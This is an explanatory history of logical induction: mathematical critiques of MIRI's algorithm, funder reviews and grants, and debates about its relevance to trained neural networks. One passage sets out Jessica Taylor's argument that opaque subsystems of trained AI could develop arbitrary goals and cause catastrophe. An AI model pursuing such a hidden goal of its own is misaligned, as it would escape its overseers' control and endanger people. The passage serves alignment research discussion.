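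The theorems about logical inductors are pointwise. In LIA, only the first n traders have joined the firm by day n, so the day's prices take no account of the infinitely many others. Someone who knows only that a market is a logical inductor can't name any of these properties that it must have acquired by a given day. One of nostalgebraist's examples was the theorem on preemptive learning. Roughly, if a polynomial-time program lists an endless series of sentences, the market's price for the nth sentence on day n eventually becomes about as good as any price it will give that sentence later. For each such list there is a day after which this holds to a given accuracy, but there may be no single day that works for infinitely many lists at once.

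Another theorem by Garrabrant and colleagues strengthens the criticism. If two computable markets differ on only finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is, because finitely many days can change a trader's total winnings only by a bounded amount. LIA would therefore still be a logical inductor if all its prices for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days were replaced with zeros, even the price of "1+1=2".

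Nostalgebraist considered the opposite change, one that removes the guarantees but leaves the early prices the same. Suppose that TradingFirm stops admitting traders after number 3↑↑↑3. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 3³, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many 3s. With a finite list of traders, the proof that LIA meets the criterion fails, and the theorems derived from the criterion no longer follow. Yet the altered program gives exactly the same prices as LIA on every day that anyone will ever see. If those prices turned out to be useful, LIA's meeting the criterion could not be the reason, because the altered program produces the same prices without meeting it.

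Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who had extended the market construction from logic to forecasting in general, answered that no trader before the cut would be able to exploit the altered program. Nostalgebraist objected that the original theorems cover infinitely many properties, that only finitely many would survive, and that working out which ones would take new mathematics. Kosoy thought this exaggerated the damage, because each theorem about a particular series of sentences, at a particular accuracy, needs only one trader. If that trader comes before the cut, the altered program keeps the property.

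### Newton's method and a list of fractions

Asymptotic results sometimes lead to practical algorithms. Nostalgebraist answered that this takes more information than convergence alone, and gave the example of finding the root of an equation, such as x² = 2. Newton's method improves a guess by following the slope of the curve. Starting from 1, it gives 3/2, 17/12, 577/408 and then 665857/470832, which is within two trillionths of the square root of 2.

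Another method is to try all fractions in some arbitrary order and keep the best one found so far. This also converges, because there are fractions arbitrarily close to the root. If the program tries the fractions between 1 and 2 in order of increasing denominator, it needs about 67 billion attempts to match Newton's fourth step. In a less sensible order, it might need any number of attempts. A proof of convergence doesn't distinguish this method from Newton's, and nostalgebraist thought that LIA, with its arbitrary list of traders, was more like this one. Nostalgebraist also compared LIA to a program that writes literature by printing every possible string of characters.

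Kosoy replied that the proof was valuable even if the requirement was too weak, because it was not obvious that any computable method could have the properties of a logical inductor, whereas it is obvious that a list of all fractions will come close to the root. She also found the list of fractions contrived in a way that the list of traders was not, though she admitted that this was subjective. Her first reply is a good defence of logical induction as mathematics, but it doesn't give a reason to expect a usable algorithm, which was what nostalgebraist doubted.

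In nostalgebraist's view, the paper combined two separate ideas. The first was to merge many traders into a single "supertrader" and set prices against it. This might well lead to something practical, particularly if someone found a good order for the traders. The second was to run through an infinite list, which produced the theorems but made no difference to what the algorithm would do in any realistic time. Learning that the algorithm satisfied the criterion had not changed how hopeful nostalgebraist was about the merging method.

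### Whether anyone can know that a run is long enough

Alex Mennen also argued from computability. In Mennen's view, an asymptotic result is encouraging when methods with that kind of guarantee usually work well at realistic sizes too. For example, the discovery of an algorithm that takes n¹² steps may lead to a practical one. But if a problem is known to have no polynomial-time solution, few people would take an exponential-time algorithm as a sign that the problem is easy in practice. Mennen thought logical induction was in a similar position, except that its waiting time was uncomputable rather than exponential.

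Mennen's version of the impossibility result covers more than theorems and holds even for very rough estimates. Suppose a program could tell how many days to run the market to get within 20 cents of any sentence's final price. Someone could then run the market for that long on each sentence and collect the sentences priced above 50 cents. Theorems have a final price of $1 and sentences that the theory refutes have a final price of $0, so the collection would include every theorem and exclude every refuted sentence. Logicians have proved that no program can separate the two groups. So there is no general method for telling when a logical inductor's price is even roughly final.

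Mennen also compared logical induction to a randomized program that answers a yes-or-no question correctly only slightly more than half the time. Running it repeatedly and taking the majority answer would eventually give a reliable result. But if its advantage over a coin toss is one part in 2¹⁰⁰, this takes something like 10⁶⁰ runs, more than anyone could finish even if each run is quick. Similarly, a fast approximation to logical induction might finish each day in a reasonable time but need more days than anyone could run.

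However, a price can be far from its final value and still be good, such as a price of 10 cents for a bet that a distant digit of pi is 7. Many of the theorems about logical inductors concern this kind of accuracy, so the market doesn't have to reach its final prices to be useful. Mennen accepted this, but noted that these theorems also describe only what happens eventually, and give no strong evidence that the good behaviour would appear within a reasonable time.

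### The comparison with learning theory

Kosoy replied that about half of theoretical computer science is asymptotic, including much of the theory of machine learning. She regarded LIA as proof that a method satisfying certain requirements exists, and she expected efficient counterparts to exist for a large and natural class of problems. As a precedent, she cited neural networks. Training them is intractable in the worst case, but gradient descent works well in practice, for reasons nobody had yet explained.

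Kosoy also argued that no learner can achieve uniform convergence over every pattern. For example, a sequence of ones might change to zeros after position k. Nobody can distinguish it from an endless sequence of ones before the change, and k can be arbitrarily large. A Bayesian reasoner, who starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates it as evidence arrives, has the same limitation. Its learning speed depends on how much probability it initially gave the true hypothesis. Kosoy mentioned David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's classic "merging of opinions" theorem, which gives conditions under which two Bayesians who see the same evidence come to make nearly the same forecasts. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, yet she noted that it had more than 500 citations.

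But learning theory also has uniform results. Suppose a learner must choose among 1,000 rules for classifying objects, one of which makes no mistakes. After about 200 random examples, it has a 95 percent chance of having ruled out every rule that errs more than 5 percent of the time. The number of examples needed is the same whichever rule is correct, so it can be calculated in advance. For infinite families of rules, theorists replace the number of rules with the VC dimension, the largest number of data points that the family can label in every possible way. If this dimension is finite, one sample size again works for the whole family.

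Some families are too rich for a uniform guarantee. A researcher fitting a curve may not know whether to use a polynomial of degree 2 or degree 20, and the family of polynomials of all degrees has infinite VC dimension. Vladimir Vapnik's structural risk minimization arranges the curves in a series of larger and larger classes and balances how well a curve fits against the size of its class. The guarantee then depends on which class contains a good answer, so it isn't uniform.

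Kosoy saw this as a close parallel to LIA. The order of the classes reflects a judgement about which hypotheses are likely, and someone using LIA could make a similar judgement by giving more weight to traders with shorter programs. Nostalgebraist objected that Vapnik's order has a mathematical justification, because the VC dimension appears in the formula for the error the learner tries to reduce. Any other order would work equally well in the limit but could be disastrous in practice. Garrabrant and colleagues had proved their theorems for any order of traders, including orders that put nonsensical traders first. Kosoy agreed that finding good properties of an ordering by program length would be interesting. She didn't know whether different programming languages would lead to similar logical inductors, as they lead to similar results, within limits, in Solomonoff's method.

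The parallel with Vapnik's method supports Kosoy's claim that a guarantee can be useful without being uniform. But with Vapnik's method, the user knows how many examples are enough for each class, and the 2016 paper gives nothing comparable for each trader. Kosoy accepted that the criterion alone was too weak, much as the merging of opinions would be too weak as a complete account of Bayesian learning. She considered it a necessary first step and expected LIA to have stronger properties that nobody had yet stated or proved.

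### Why no single day can serve for every trader

Another reply, apparently by Sam Eisenstat, a mathematician who worked with MIRI, accepted that the guarantees were pointwise but argued that this was as much as anyone could ask. A single polynomial-time trader can look for proofs by many different strategies and bet against inconsistencies and statistical errors in a set of sentences that grows every day. The market must eventually stop losing to this trader, so it must eventually do well on all of these tasks together.

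Eisenstat also explained why a stronger, uniform requirement would fail. Suppose a market had to ensure that, after some day, no trader could increase its money by more than 1 percent. A block of six digits far out in the expansion of pi has a million possible values, and if nothing favours one over another, the market should price each at about a millionth of a dollar. Some trader has the correct digits written into its program, so it can buy shares in the right answer and multiply its money by about a million. However late the chosen day, there are blocks that the market can't yet compute, and traders whose programs happen to contain them. No computable market could price all of these correctly in advance, so a trader's profit doesn't always mean that the market's prices were unreasonable.

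According to Eisenstat, one can ask for a separate limit on each trader's winnings. Learning theory has a similar idea, the mistake bound. Suppose 1,024 experts make yes-or-no predictions every day and one of them is never wrong. A forecaster who follows the majority of the experts that have made no mistakes so far will be wrong at most ten times, because each error eliminates at least half of the remaining experts. The bound does not restrict when the errors happen, so they could come in the first ten days or be spread over a thousand years.

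Nostalgebraist was not satisfied. The 2016 paper had introduced the idea of judging beliefs by whether polynomial-time traders can exploit them, so the idea was open to criticism in a way an established definition might not be. If it allowed only weak theorems and ruled out the most obvious improvement, nostalgebraist thought this suggested it was the wrong way to frame the problem. The criterion might serve as a sanity check, but a fast and useful algorithm might even have to fail it.

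The two sides agreed about some of the paper's claims. Eisenstat thought that LIA's traders were a collection of models but not an ensemble in any meaningful sense, which made the paper's comparison with practical programs that combine several predictors confusing. Eisenstat also doubted that any practical algorithm would look much like a logical inductor, because such an algorithm would have to find a fixed point at every step.

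### A ceiling on each trader's winnings

LIA does limit each trader's winnings, although Garrabrant and colleagues didn't state the limit as a theorem. It follows from their proof that no trader exploits LIA, in which the firm's total gain stays below $1 and the copies' weighted losses never exceed $2. Let B be the winnings of the copy of trader k that has a budget of b dollars, on any day and in any world plausible on that day. Since this copy has weight 2^(−k−b), 2^(−k−b) × B must be less than 3, which gives

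B < 3 × 2^(k+b).

If a trader's losses never reach b dollars, Budgeter never interferes with it, and the same ceiling applies to the trader's own winnings after it joins the firm. With a budget of $1, the ceiling is $12 for the first trader in the list and about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars for trader 100, which is tens of quadrillions of times the yearly output of the world economy. Kosoy gave a similar inequality for her own forecasting method. With LIA's weights, her inequality would give a ceiling of 2 × 2^(k+b).

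The practical meaning of a 10³⁰-dollar ceiling depends on how the trader bets. The trader in the argument for provability induction buys theorems priced below 90 cents, one after another. It needs a budget of $2, since it can lose up to a dollar. If it buys one share each time, it may gain only 10 cents per theorem. In hundredth place on the list, it could therefore make about 10³² such purchases before reaching its ceiling.

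A bolder trader would start with one dollar and always buy as many shares as it has dollars. It still risks only its original dollar and its past winnings, and each success increases its money by at least 10 percent, so after m successes it has at least 1.1ᵐ dollars. If this trader makes its first purchase after joining the firm, it reaches the ceiling after about 750 successes if it is in hundredth place, or about 100 if it is in tenth. (These figures ignore the small adjustments needed to make the trades continuous.) LIA's prices can therefore give this trader only a few hundred such bargains, however long LIA runs. This is a far better guarantee than the size of the ceiling suggests.

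The ceiling still doesn't give a date. While the trader waits for a proof, its money is tied up, so it can't profit from the market's other mistakes. The market might underprice a thousand theorems during that wait, and this trader's record would include only the one it had bought. By the argument about provability, no program can compute in general how long the wait might be.

The market that sets every price to zero for 10¹⁰⁰ days is a logical inductor, even though a trader could collect a free share of "1+1=2" every day and make 10¹⁰⁰ dollars. That is well above LIA's ceiling for a trader with a $1 budget anywhere in the first 300 places. Nostalgebraist was therefore right that the criterion alone guarantees nothing about any finite period. LIA's ceilings, in contrast, hold from the first day. If someone cut the list at trader 3↑↑↑3, they would still hold for every trader before the cut.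 This supports Kosoy's and Eisenstat's view that the algorithm has useful properties beyond the criterion. But the ceiling doubles with each place in the list, so its value depends on the order of the traders, which the paper left open. Later researchers tried to obtain more useful regret bounds.

### The limiting prices fail the criterion

Each sentence's price in a logical inductor approaches a final value as the days pass. The final prices obey the laws of probability, and every theorem's final price is $1. But a researcher writing as Diffractor discovered that these prices fail the logical induction criterion. A polynomial-time trader could exploit a market that listed the final prices on the first day and never changed them.

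The argument uses an infinite series of yes-or-no questions, and the theory can't rule out any combination of answers to them. The first m questions have 2ᵐ possible combinations of answers. Exactly one of these is true, so their prices add up to $1, and at least one costs no more than 2^(−m) dollars. The first 20 questions have 1,048,576 combinations, and the cheapest costs less than a ten-thousandth of a cent.

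The trader goes through all the combinations in order. Each day it sells the shares it bought the day before and spends a dollar on the next combination. Since prices never change, it always gets its dollar back. When it reaches the cheapest combination at stage 20, its dollar buys more than a million shares. In a world where that combination is true, the trader is a million dollars ahead that day. At stage 40 it could be a trillion dollars ahead. Its possible winnings have no upper limit, and its losses never exceed a dollar, so it exploits the market.

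The trader never collects any of this money, because it sells its shares the next day for what it paid. It counts as exploiting the market only because the criterion is based on the trader's best day in any plausible world. LIA avoids the problem by setting each day's prices in response to that day's orders, which a fixed list of prices can't do.

Diffractor took this as a sign that the criterion was too strong, because it seemed to restrict how prices move on their way to the limit, when one might expect it to describe where they end up. One proposed repair was to ignore winnings that occur only in a negligible set of worlds. The trader does best in an odd world where the lower-priced answer to every question is true, and no program can list that world's answers. If a program could list them, another property of logical inductors would keep the prices of those combinations of answers above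 some fixed positive amount.

Diffractor also proposed counting a trader as exploiting the market only if its winnings grow towards infinity and stay high, instead of rising briefly and falling back. Eisenstat replied that no fixed list of prices would pass this test either. A trader can spend 50 cents on shares in one answer priced at 50 cents or less, then 25 cents on shares in a combination of that answer and a second, priced at 25 cents or less, and so on, adding one answer each time. It spends at most a dollar in total and gets at least one share at every stage. If all the answers it chooses are true, each share is worth a dollar, and the number of shares it holds grows without limit. Eisenstat presented this as a sketch, because the trader must also choose the answers without breaking the rule that trades vary continuously with prices.

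When a reader later called the result troubling, a researcher who had worked on the problem with Eisenstat replied that it was puzzling but far from damning. It conflicts with the intuition that a reasoner's updates should lead towards maximal knowledge, but logical inductors fit that intuition in another way, since they eventually trust their future opinions more than their present ones. The researcher thought the paper's real mistake was to define success relative to a single deductive process, when a reasoning method should produce prices from the theorems so far and meet the criterion whichever deductive process supplies them. LIA already does this, because Garrabrant and colleagues showed how to construct it for any deductive process.

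No fixed list of prices can meet this requirement. Suppose the list prices some undecided sentence at 90 cents. One possible deductive process adds the sentence's negation as an axiom, and a trader facing that process could sell a share for 90 cents every day and never have to pay out. A list that succeeds with one process does so because someone fitted it to that process beforehand. According to the same researcher, a weaker form of the criterion allows constant prices for a single process, but any method that meets the weaker form for every process also meets the original form for every process. If so, relaxing the criterion would admit no interesting new methods. The researcher gave this result from memory, credited most of the proof to Eisenstat, and said it might need extra technical assumptions. The proof was still unwritten when readers asked for it.

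## The objection that the theory does not describe trained systems, 2016 to 2018

Even if a logical inductor ran quickly and settled by a known date, it might not help make a neural network safe. Gradient descent trains a network by adjusting millions of numbers until its outputs are good. Nobody writes the rules by which the network reasons, and its designers often can't tell how it arrives at its outputs. Critics doubted that a theory of ideal reasoning would fit what happens inside such a system. Some of them worked for or advised Open Philanthropy, a funder that recommends grants to the foundation Good Ventures, and their doubts affected how much money MIRI received.

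### The 2016 reviews

In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results of the previous 18 months. MIRI sent five, all in HRAD and four of them on logical uncertainty. Four technical advisors, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, reviewed the four results that existed in writing, with two advisors reading each. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the same four as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought this research would make AI safer.

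Logical induction was the fifth result, and no outside reviewer saw it. MIRI hadn't written it up yet and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation of it and wrote reviews. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the resulting grant to August 2016, a month before the paper appeared. The 2016 verdict was therefore mostly about earlier work. MIRI considered the new result more impressive, but Open Philanthropy said it would remain very unsure about this until it could study a finished paper.

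The reviewers were most impressed by a 2015 paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on proofs about proofs. It addresses a problem for a program that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. Each new version must be able to do the same for its successor. Gödel showed that a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so a program can't simply verify another program that relies on the same proof system. Fallenstein and Kumar built a hierarchy of such systems in software, in which each extra level requires a stronger assumption about the existence of very large infinite sets. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside expert estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project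 immediately. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried their method on an actual self-updating program. One of the advisors called the paper the most impressive work by MIRI that they knew of, but doubted that the problem would ever come up, because they expected future AI systems to reason by heuristics and use logic only where it was useful.

### What the reviewers said about the precursors

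The other two finished papers presented MIRI's spring 2016 methods, one for learning logical relations and one for learning frequencies. The reviews of these papers are the closest thing to a published outside review of logical induction from that year, and several of their criticisms also apply to logical induction.

An outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence*, the paper on logical relations, observed that its algorithm took doubly exponential time. The reviewer also strongly suspected that no program could determine how close an early estimate was to the final probability. Mennen raised much the same difficulty for logical induction.

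One of the advisors went further and asked what the property had to do with safety. A system that overlooks some pattern may be safe if it is well calibrated, meaning that the things it calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. A system with the property could still be dangerous when its computation is limited, because the definition allows it to be certain of an unproved claim as long as more computation would eventually correct the mistake.

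This advisor wanted to know whether a particular, finished system was behaving reasonably, and gave double Q-learning as an example of research that answers such questions. It repaired a flaw that could make a real system overconfident. Ordinary Q-learning, a common method for training a program by reward, estimates how good each possible action is and takes the highest estimate as the value of the situation. This makes it too optimistic: if ten actions are all worth zero and each estimate has a typical random error of one point, the highest of the ten will be about 1.5 on average. Double Q-learning corrects this by choosing the action with one set of estimates and valuing it with another.

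The same advisor suggested studying logical consistency in AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading professional at Go in 2016. AlphaGo estimates the chance of winning from a position. If a player can move to a position that is certain to win, the current position is also certain to win, so the two estimates should agree. Researchers could check whether such estimates become more consistent as the system gets larger, and the advisor expected this work to easily produce stronger results than MIRI's.

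Soares agreed that work like double Q-learning was worthwhile but thought that the machine learning community would do it anyway, so MIRI could add more elsewhere. He also denied that the theory was irrelevant to systems that rely on heuristics. He argued that if heuristics approximate a way of reasoning that wouldn't work, they probably won't work well either, and that paradoxes of self-reference can cause problems even for systems that don't use logic. The point about approximation is a fair warning to anyone designing heuristics by hand, but applying it to a trained network assumes that the network's heuristics approximate some ideal that a theory could identify, which the reviewers doubted.

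The paper on frequencies, which concerned a forecaster that chooses among experts while the answers arrive after longer and longer delays, got worse reviews. One outside reviewer thought that a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Another found gaps in the proof and thought that allowing unlimited computing power was close to self-defeating, because the original problem was a shortage of it. Jessica Taylor, a co-author of this paper and of "Logical Induction", posted clarifications of the proof.

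Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax" and the result small, but one complaint rested on a misunderstanding. The second reviewer asked why the paper hadn't used a standard method that gives more weight to experts with good records. In the paper's counterexample, each coin toss fixes the answers to a long run of questions, and the runs keep getting longer. By the end of a run of heads, the standard method gives heads a probability near 1, although the next toss is still fair.

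Open Philanthropy called the reviewed work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with Fallenstein and Kumar's paper as a notable exception. It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. MIRI had warned that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made progress. Before the reviews, Soares had estimated a 60 percent chance that the outside reception of *Inductive Coherence* would be lukewarm, a 20 percent chance that it would be good, and a 20 percent chance that it would be bad. His forecast shows that he understood the audience, but because MIRI expected a lukewarm response in either case, that response couldn't be strong evidence for or against its progress.

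The advisors agreed more about the work's relevance. They generally didn't think solving the agent foundations problems would be crucial for reducing AI risk. There was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

### The first grant

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead, about a quarter of MIRI's budget. MIRI (2016) announced this as its largest grant to date.

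Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving anything had little to do with the papers. MIRI had described the problem of aligning AI in depth as early as 2001, when few others paid attention to it, and had drawn other people into the field. It was also starting a second research programme, on machine learning, which the reviewers might like better. Open Philanthropy was unsure of its own judgement because so few people were qualified to assess the research. Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

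The funder wrote that one could argue for any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It expected to renew the grant after a year, but said that in two years it would probably want a stronger argument for the relevance of agent foundations, impressive results from the machine learning programme, or some other new benefit.

### Reasoning that designers understand and reasoning that arises inside

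MIRI's best answer to the charge of irrelevance was that it did this research because it, too, expected trained systems to be hard to understand. Taylor made this argument early in 2017, and MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) pointed readers to it.

Taylor distinguished top-level reasoning, which a system's designers understand, from subsystem reasoning, which the system produces without their understanding how. AlphaGo's designers understood its search through possible moves and how it learned by playing against itself, but not how its neural network judged which moves looked promising. Taylor thought AlphaGo's strength came mostly from the parts they understood, but that this could change. Given enough computation, a program that breeds video game players by selection might come to depend on whatever planning the successful players did, and its designers might know nothing about that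 planning.

Taylor argued that AI systems powerful enough to decide the future course of the world would have to be good at choosing actions by predicting their consequences, as people are when they make plans that take years. On this account, if AI research continued on its usual path, this ability would appear in the subsystems, probably with a more or less arbitrary goal, since nobody would have put the right one there. A very powerful system with such a goal would cause a catastrophe. HRAD was an attempt to discover a simple core of good reasoning that engineers could build into the part of the system they understood.

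The theory was then meant to guide people towards building a different kind of system, so it didn't have to describe existing networks. Soares added that he did not think anyone needed to understand good reasoning to build a highly capable AI. He would have been less worried if such understanding were necessary, because ignorance would then delay the danger.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher whose conversation with Taylor had prompted the post, was most sceptical of the first step. AlphaGo predicts the consequences of moves but does not model consequences outside the game, and he thought that the first decisive systems might be similarly limited to certain domains. Another commenter agreed with Taylor that the most capable reasoning would arise inside trained systems, but expected it to be a pile of hacks with no simple description. In that case there might be no core for HRAD to find. Taylor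 acknowledged that nobody had clearly argued that logical uncertainty and decision theory were the right places to look for the core. They were chosen mostly because of intuitions that were hard to spell out.

Logical induction fits this plan awkwardly. Taylor's examples of opaque subsystems included the programs that Solomonoff's method uses as hypotheses, some of which might be reasoners with goals of their own. LIA's traders are also arbitrary programs, and TradingFirm rewards them for profitable bets however they reason. LIA's designers understand the market, but they would understand a successful trader no better than AlphaGo's designers understood its network.

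### Dewey's assessment of 2017

Later in 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of HRAD. He presented it as a snapshot of his views and thought parts of it would very likely turn out to be wrong. He agreed that existing theories such as Solomonoff's were unsatisfactory accounts of how an AI should reason, and that people should be very worried about any advanced AI unless they had a description of how it worked that gave them confidence in it. But he doubted that HRAD would provide such a description.

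As Dewey understood it, HRAD aimed for complete axiomatic theories, which fully describe some aspect of reasoning using axioms chosen because they or their consequences seem desirable. The logical induction criterion, which "Logical Induction" recommends for its consequences, is a good example.

Dewey's first reason for doubt was that he had found no case in which anyone had used a theory like this to predict, explain or fix a fault in an AI system, or to design a system that avoided one. The closest candidates were Solomonoff induction and AIXI, but neither seemed to have been applicable to real systems. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which uses Solomonoff's method to predict the results of its actions and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. He thought that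 a theory of logical uncertainty might also provide inspiration, but MIRI was claiming much more than that for its theory.

He acknowledged that perhaps too few people had tried. But if HRAD was going to apply to advanced AI, he expected some of its early results to apply to current systems, particularly if the advanced ones resembled them. An attempt to apply it to current systems was the thing most likely to change his mind. One possible test came up in the discussion of his post. AlphaGo is uncertain about the result of a calculation it can't finish, so a theory of logical uncertainty might show how such a program could fail.

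Dewey also thought that engineers might find the theories too demanding to use directly, and that approximations might lose the properties that made the theories attractive. He had gathered no evidence on this, but the cut-down version of LIA proposed for testing would lose the full algorithm's guarantees.

In theory, a network that learns to predict its next input could be described as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. Dewey doubted that this description, even if correct, would help anyone understand how the network worked or when it might fail, because the theory's concepts could be too far from the ones that best describe the network. Logical induction would raise the same difficulty, since a network contains no list of traders. A researcher would first have to decide which of its signals to treat as prices and what could count as a bet against them.

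Dewey put the chance that HRAD would be applicable to advanced AI at about 25 percent, and a large part of that came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite unlike the machine learning of the time. He also counted it against HRAD that few AI researchers supported it. MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unusual style, which could explain some of the researchers' lack of interest. But the reviewers had generally described the papers accurately and thoughtfully, and other problems that MIRI had proposed, such as corrigibility, had attracted prominent researchers. Dewey's one example on the other side was MIRI's decision theory, which he was fairly sure was a significant advance in philosophy even though few professional philosophers had taken it up.

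Given both concerns, he thought there was about a 20 percent chance that HRAD would significantly help people build aligned AI in time if it matured while relatively little other alignment research took place. His estimate fell to about 10 percent once he took other research into account, which means he expected that research to make HRAD unnecessary in about half of the cases where it would otherwise have helped.

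Dewey's alternative, which came mostly from Christiano, was to train AI systems to reason in steps that people had demonstrated or would approve of. A system could then reach a very harmful decision only through a chain of steps that people endorsed. It could also learn to ask for help when it was in an unfamiliar situation or unsure what people would accept. Christiano argued that it would need only a rough understanding of what people want, since that is enough to guess that they don't want to be killed. Dewey thought this approach suited existing machine learning far better than HRAD did. However, he admitted that little work had been done on it and that some parts of HRAD, perhaps including logical uncertainty, might be needed to make it reliable.

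Dewey did not want MIRI to stop. Few others would fund or carry out HRAD research, so supporting it could make a difference if it proved important. He thought it would be a mistake to assign a probability as low as 1 percent to MIRI being closer to the truth than he was. MIRI seemed to him about the right size to keep gathering evidence, and he was ambivalent about funding it to do more HRAD work.

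### The replies to Dewey

Soares thought Dewey had summarized MIRI's reasons decently but changed one of the premises. Soares wrote that small early mistakes in a design could make the resulting system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the decision in the 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. The choice looked minor, but it was still a major source of security flaws decades later. Soares did not expect an AI to need a proof of safety or bug-free code. He thought a careful team would most likely fail because it couldn't build advanced AI at all, or because it could see that its system was misaligned but couldn't find a way to fix it in time.

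Soares responded to the argument from precedent by suggesting that AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using, such as complexity penalties and searches through trees of possible actions. He thought the work of Shannon, Turing and Thomas Bayes, and Judea Pearl's theory of causes, were better examples of useful theory. Researchers often justify machine learning methods by showing that they follow from Bayesian principles, and Soares expected a good model of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way.

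These examples show that abstract theory can matter to engineers, and Dewey wanted more time to think about them. They offer less support for logical induction, because anyone can apply Bayes's rule to a small problem with pencil and paper and get a useful answer, whereas "Logical Induction" does not describe a problem on which it would be practical to run LIA.

A reader of the exchange suggested a more modest role for HRAD. When several processes in a program use the same data, they can corrupt it or end up waiting for each other forever. Engineers use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, to specify requirements such as "a process that wants a resource will eventually get it". The specification helps people build one part of the program correctly, though it doesn't describe the whole program or make it efficient. HRAD might likewise supply requirements for part of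 an AI's design. The example is also relevant to the complaint about limits, since the requirement is useful even though "eventually" sets no deadline. But engineers can often check whether their program meets the requirement, and logical induction came with no comparable way to check a neural network.

Another defence was that practical systems might resemble logical inductors closely enough for the theory's lessons to apply to them. A sceptic had pointed out that nobody needs Solomonoff induction to build or think about neural networks, and expected the same to be true of logical induction. A researcher who had used logical inductors to re-examine old questions in decision theory had the intuition that practical systems would come "close enough" to satisfying the criterion for most or all of the points they had made with logical inductors to hold for those systems too. The exact definition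 of a logical inductor then made it possible to test further ideas. The researcher added that much of this intuition could also come from the existing theory of online learning.

The claim is hard to assess because the criterion does not define closeness, and no finite record of prices can satisfy or violate the criterion. The researcher's idea would need a finite measure, such as how much a particular set of simple traders could win by betting against a system's probabilities a given number of times. If the system lost little, that would show that it avoids the mistakes those traders can detect.

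Christiano raised a different problem, which was that logical inductors have reliability problems like those of machine learning. A hypothesis, whether it is a trader or a neural network, can predict well on everything seen so far and then fail disastrously in a new situation. He was replying to Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to these debates, who had complained that Christiano's approach seemed more promising than MIRI's only because fewer people had examined it. Christiano granted the general point but said that his approach was concrete enough to criticize, and that many of its problems would arise for MIRI too. He concluded that researchers should work on the problems both approaches shared before turning to logical uncertainty or decision theory. If he was right, even a perfect and fast logical inductor would have left one of the main dangers of trained systems in place.

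Dai also questioned the choice of judges. All four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors had a background in machine learning or favoured an alignment approach that relied on it, and Christiano and Amodei worked at OpenAI, another of the funder's grantees. Another commenter answered that Christiano had started out pursuing MIRI's approach and probably knew its work better than anyone outside the organisation. Dai then listed several other people who knew it well. Because the advisors shared this leaning towards machine learning, their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be, but Christiano's history makes it less likely that they had failed to understand MIRI.

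### The second grant

One sceptic of MIRI's fundraising discounted the early excitement about logical induction because the people blogging about it were former MIRI staff or already in MIRI's circle. The sceptic bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000, at even odds, on whether Open Philanthropy's next review would be more favourable.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3.75 million to MIRI over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The grant came to $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the previous rate and not far below the $1.5 million Open Philanthropy had decided against in 2016.

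The first reason Open Philanthropy gave for its grant to MIRI was "a very positive review" of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. The researcher was considered outstanding in their field and by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It also worried less about appearing to endorse MIRI, because it had since made several other grants in AI safety. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quoted the passage about the review to its supporters.

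Logical induction had therefore helped MIRI get a large grant, but it hadn't convinced the funder that agent foundations would make AI safer. Open Philanthropy wrote that the balance of its advisors' opinions "still leaves us skeptical". It did see a more robust case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other work on AI safety. Dewey's 10 percent would fit that description. Open Philanthropy also said that one such review would not normally lead it to make a comparable grant, and that it gave this review so much weight because of MIRI's thoughtfulness, values and history in the field. It named neither the reviewer nor the features of logical induction that had impressed them, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the praise was for the mathematics or for its use in making trained systems safe.

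In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $2,652,500 over two years and wrote that its view of the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI had changed little.

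## Attempts to make the theory finite and usable, 2017 to 2026

Dewey had said that an attempt to apply the theory to current systems was the thing most likely to change his mind, and nostalgebraist had wanted results that hold within a realistic time. After 2017 several researchers worked on one or the other of these problems, but hardly anyone tried to run LIA itself.

### Running the 2016 algorithm

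The Python package on PyPI seems to be the only public implementation of LIA, and its output shows how little the theory guarantees about the first few days. The sample program gives the market two observations and prints the prices after each. After the first, "the sky is blue" costs $1, while "the sky is blue or the sky is green" costs nothing. A trader could take a share of the second sentence for free and sell a share of the first for $1. Since the first sentence implies the second, the trade makes at least $1 whatever colour the sky is. After the second observation, the first sentence costs nothing and the second costs $1.

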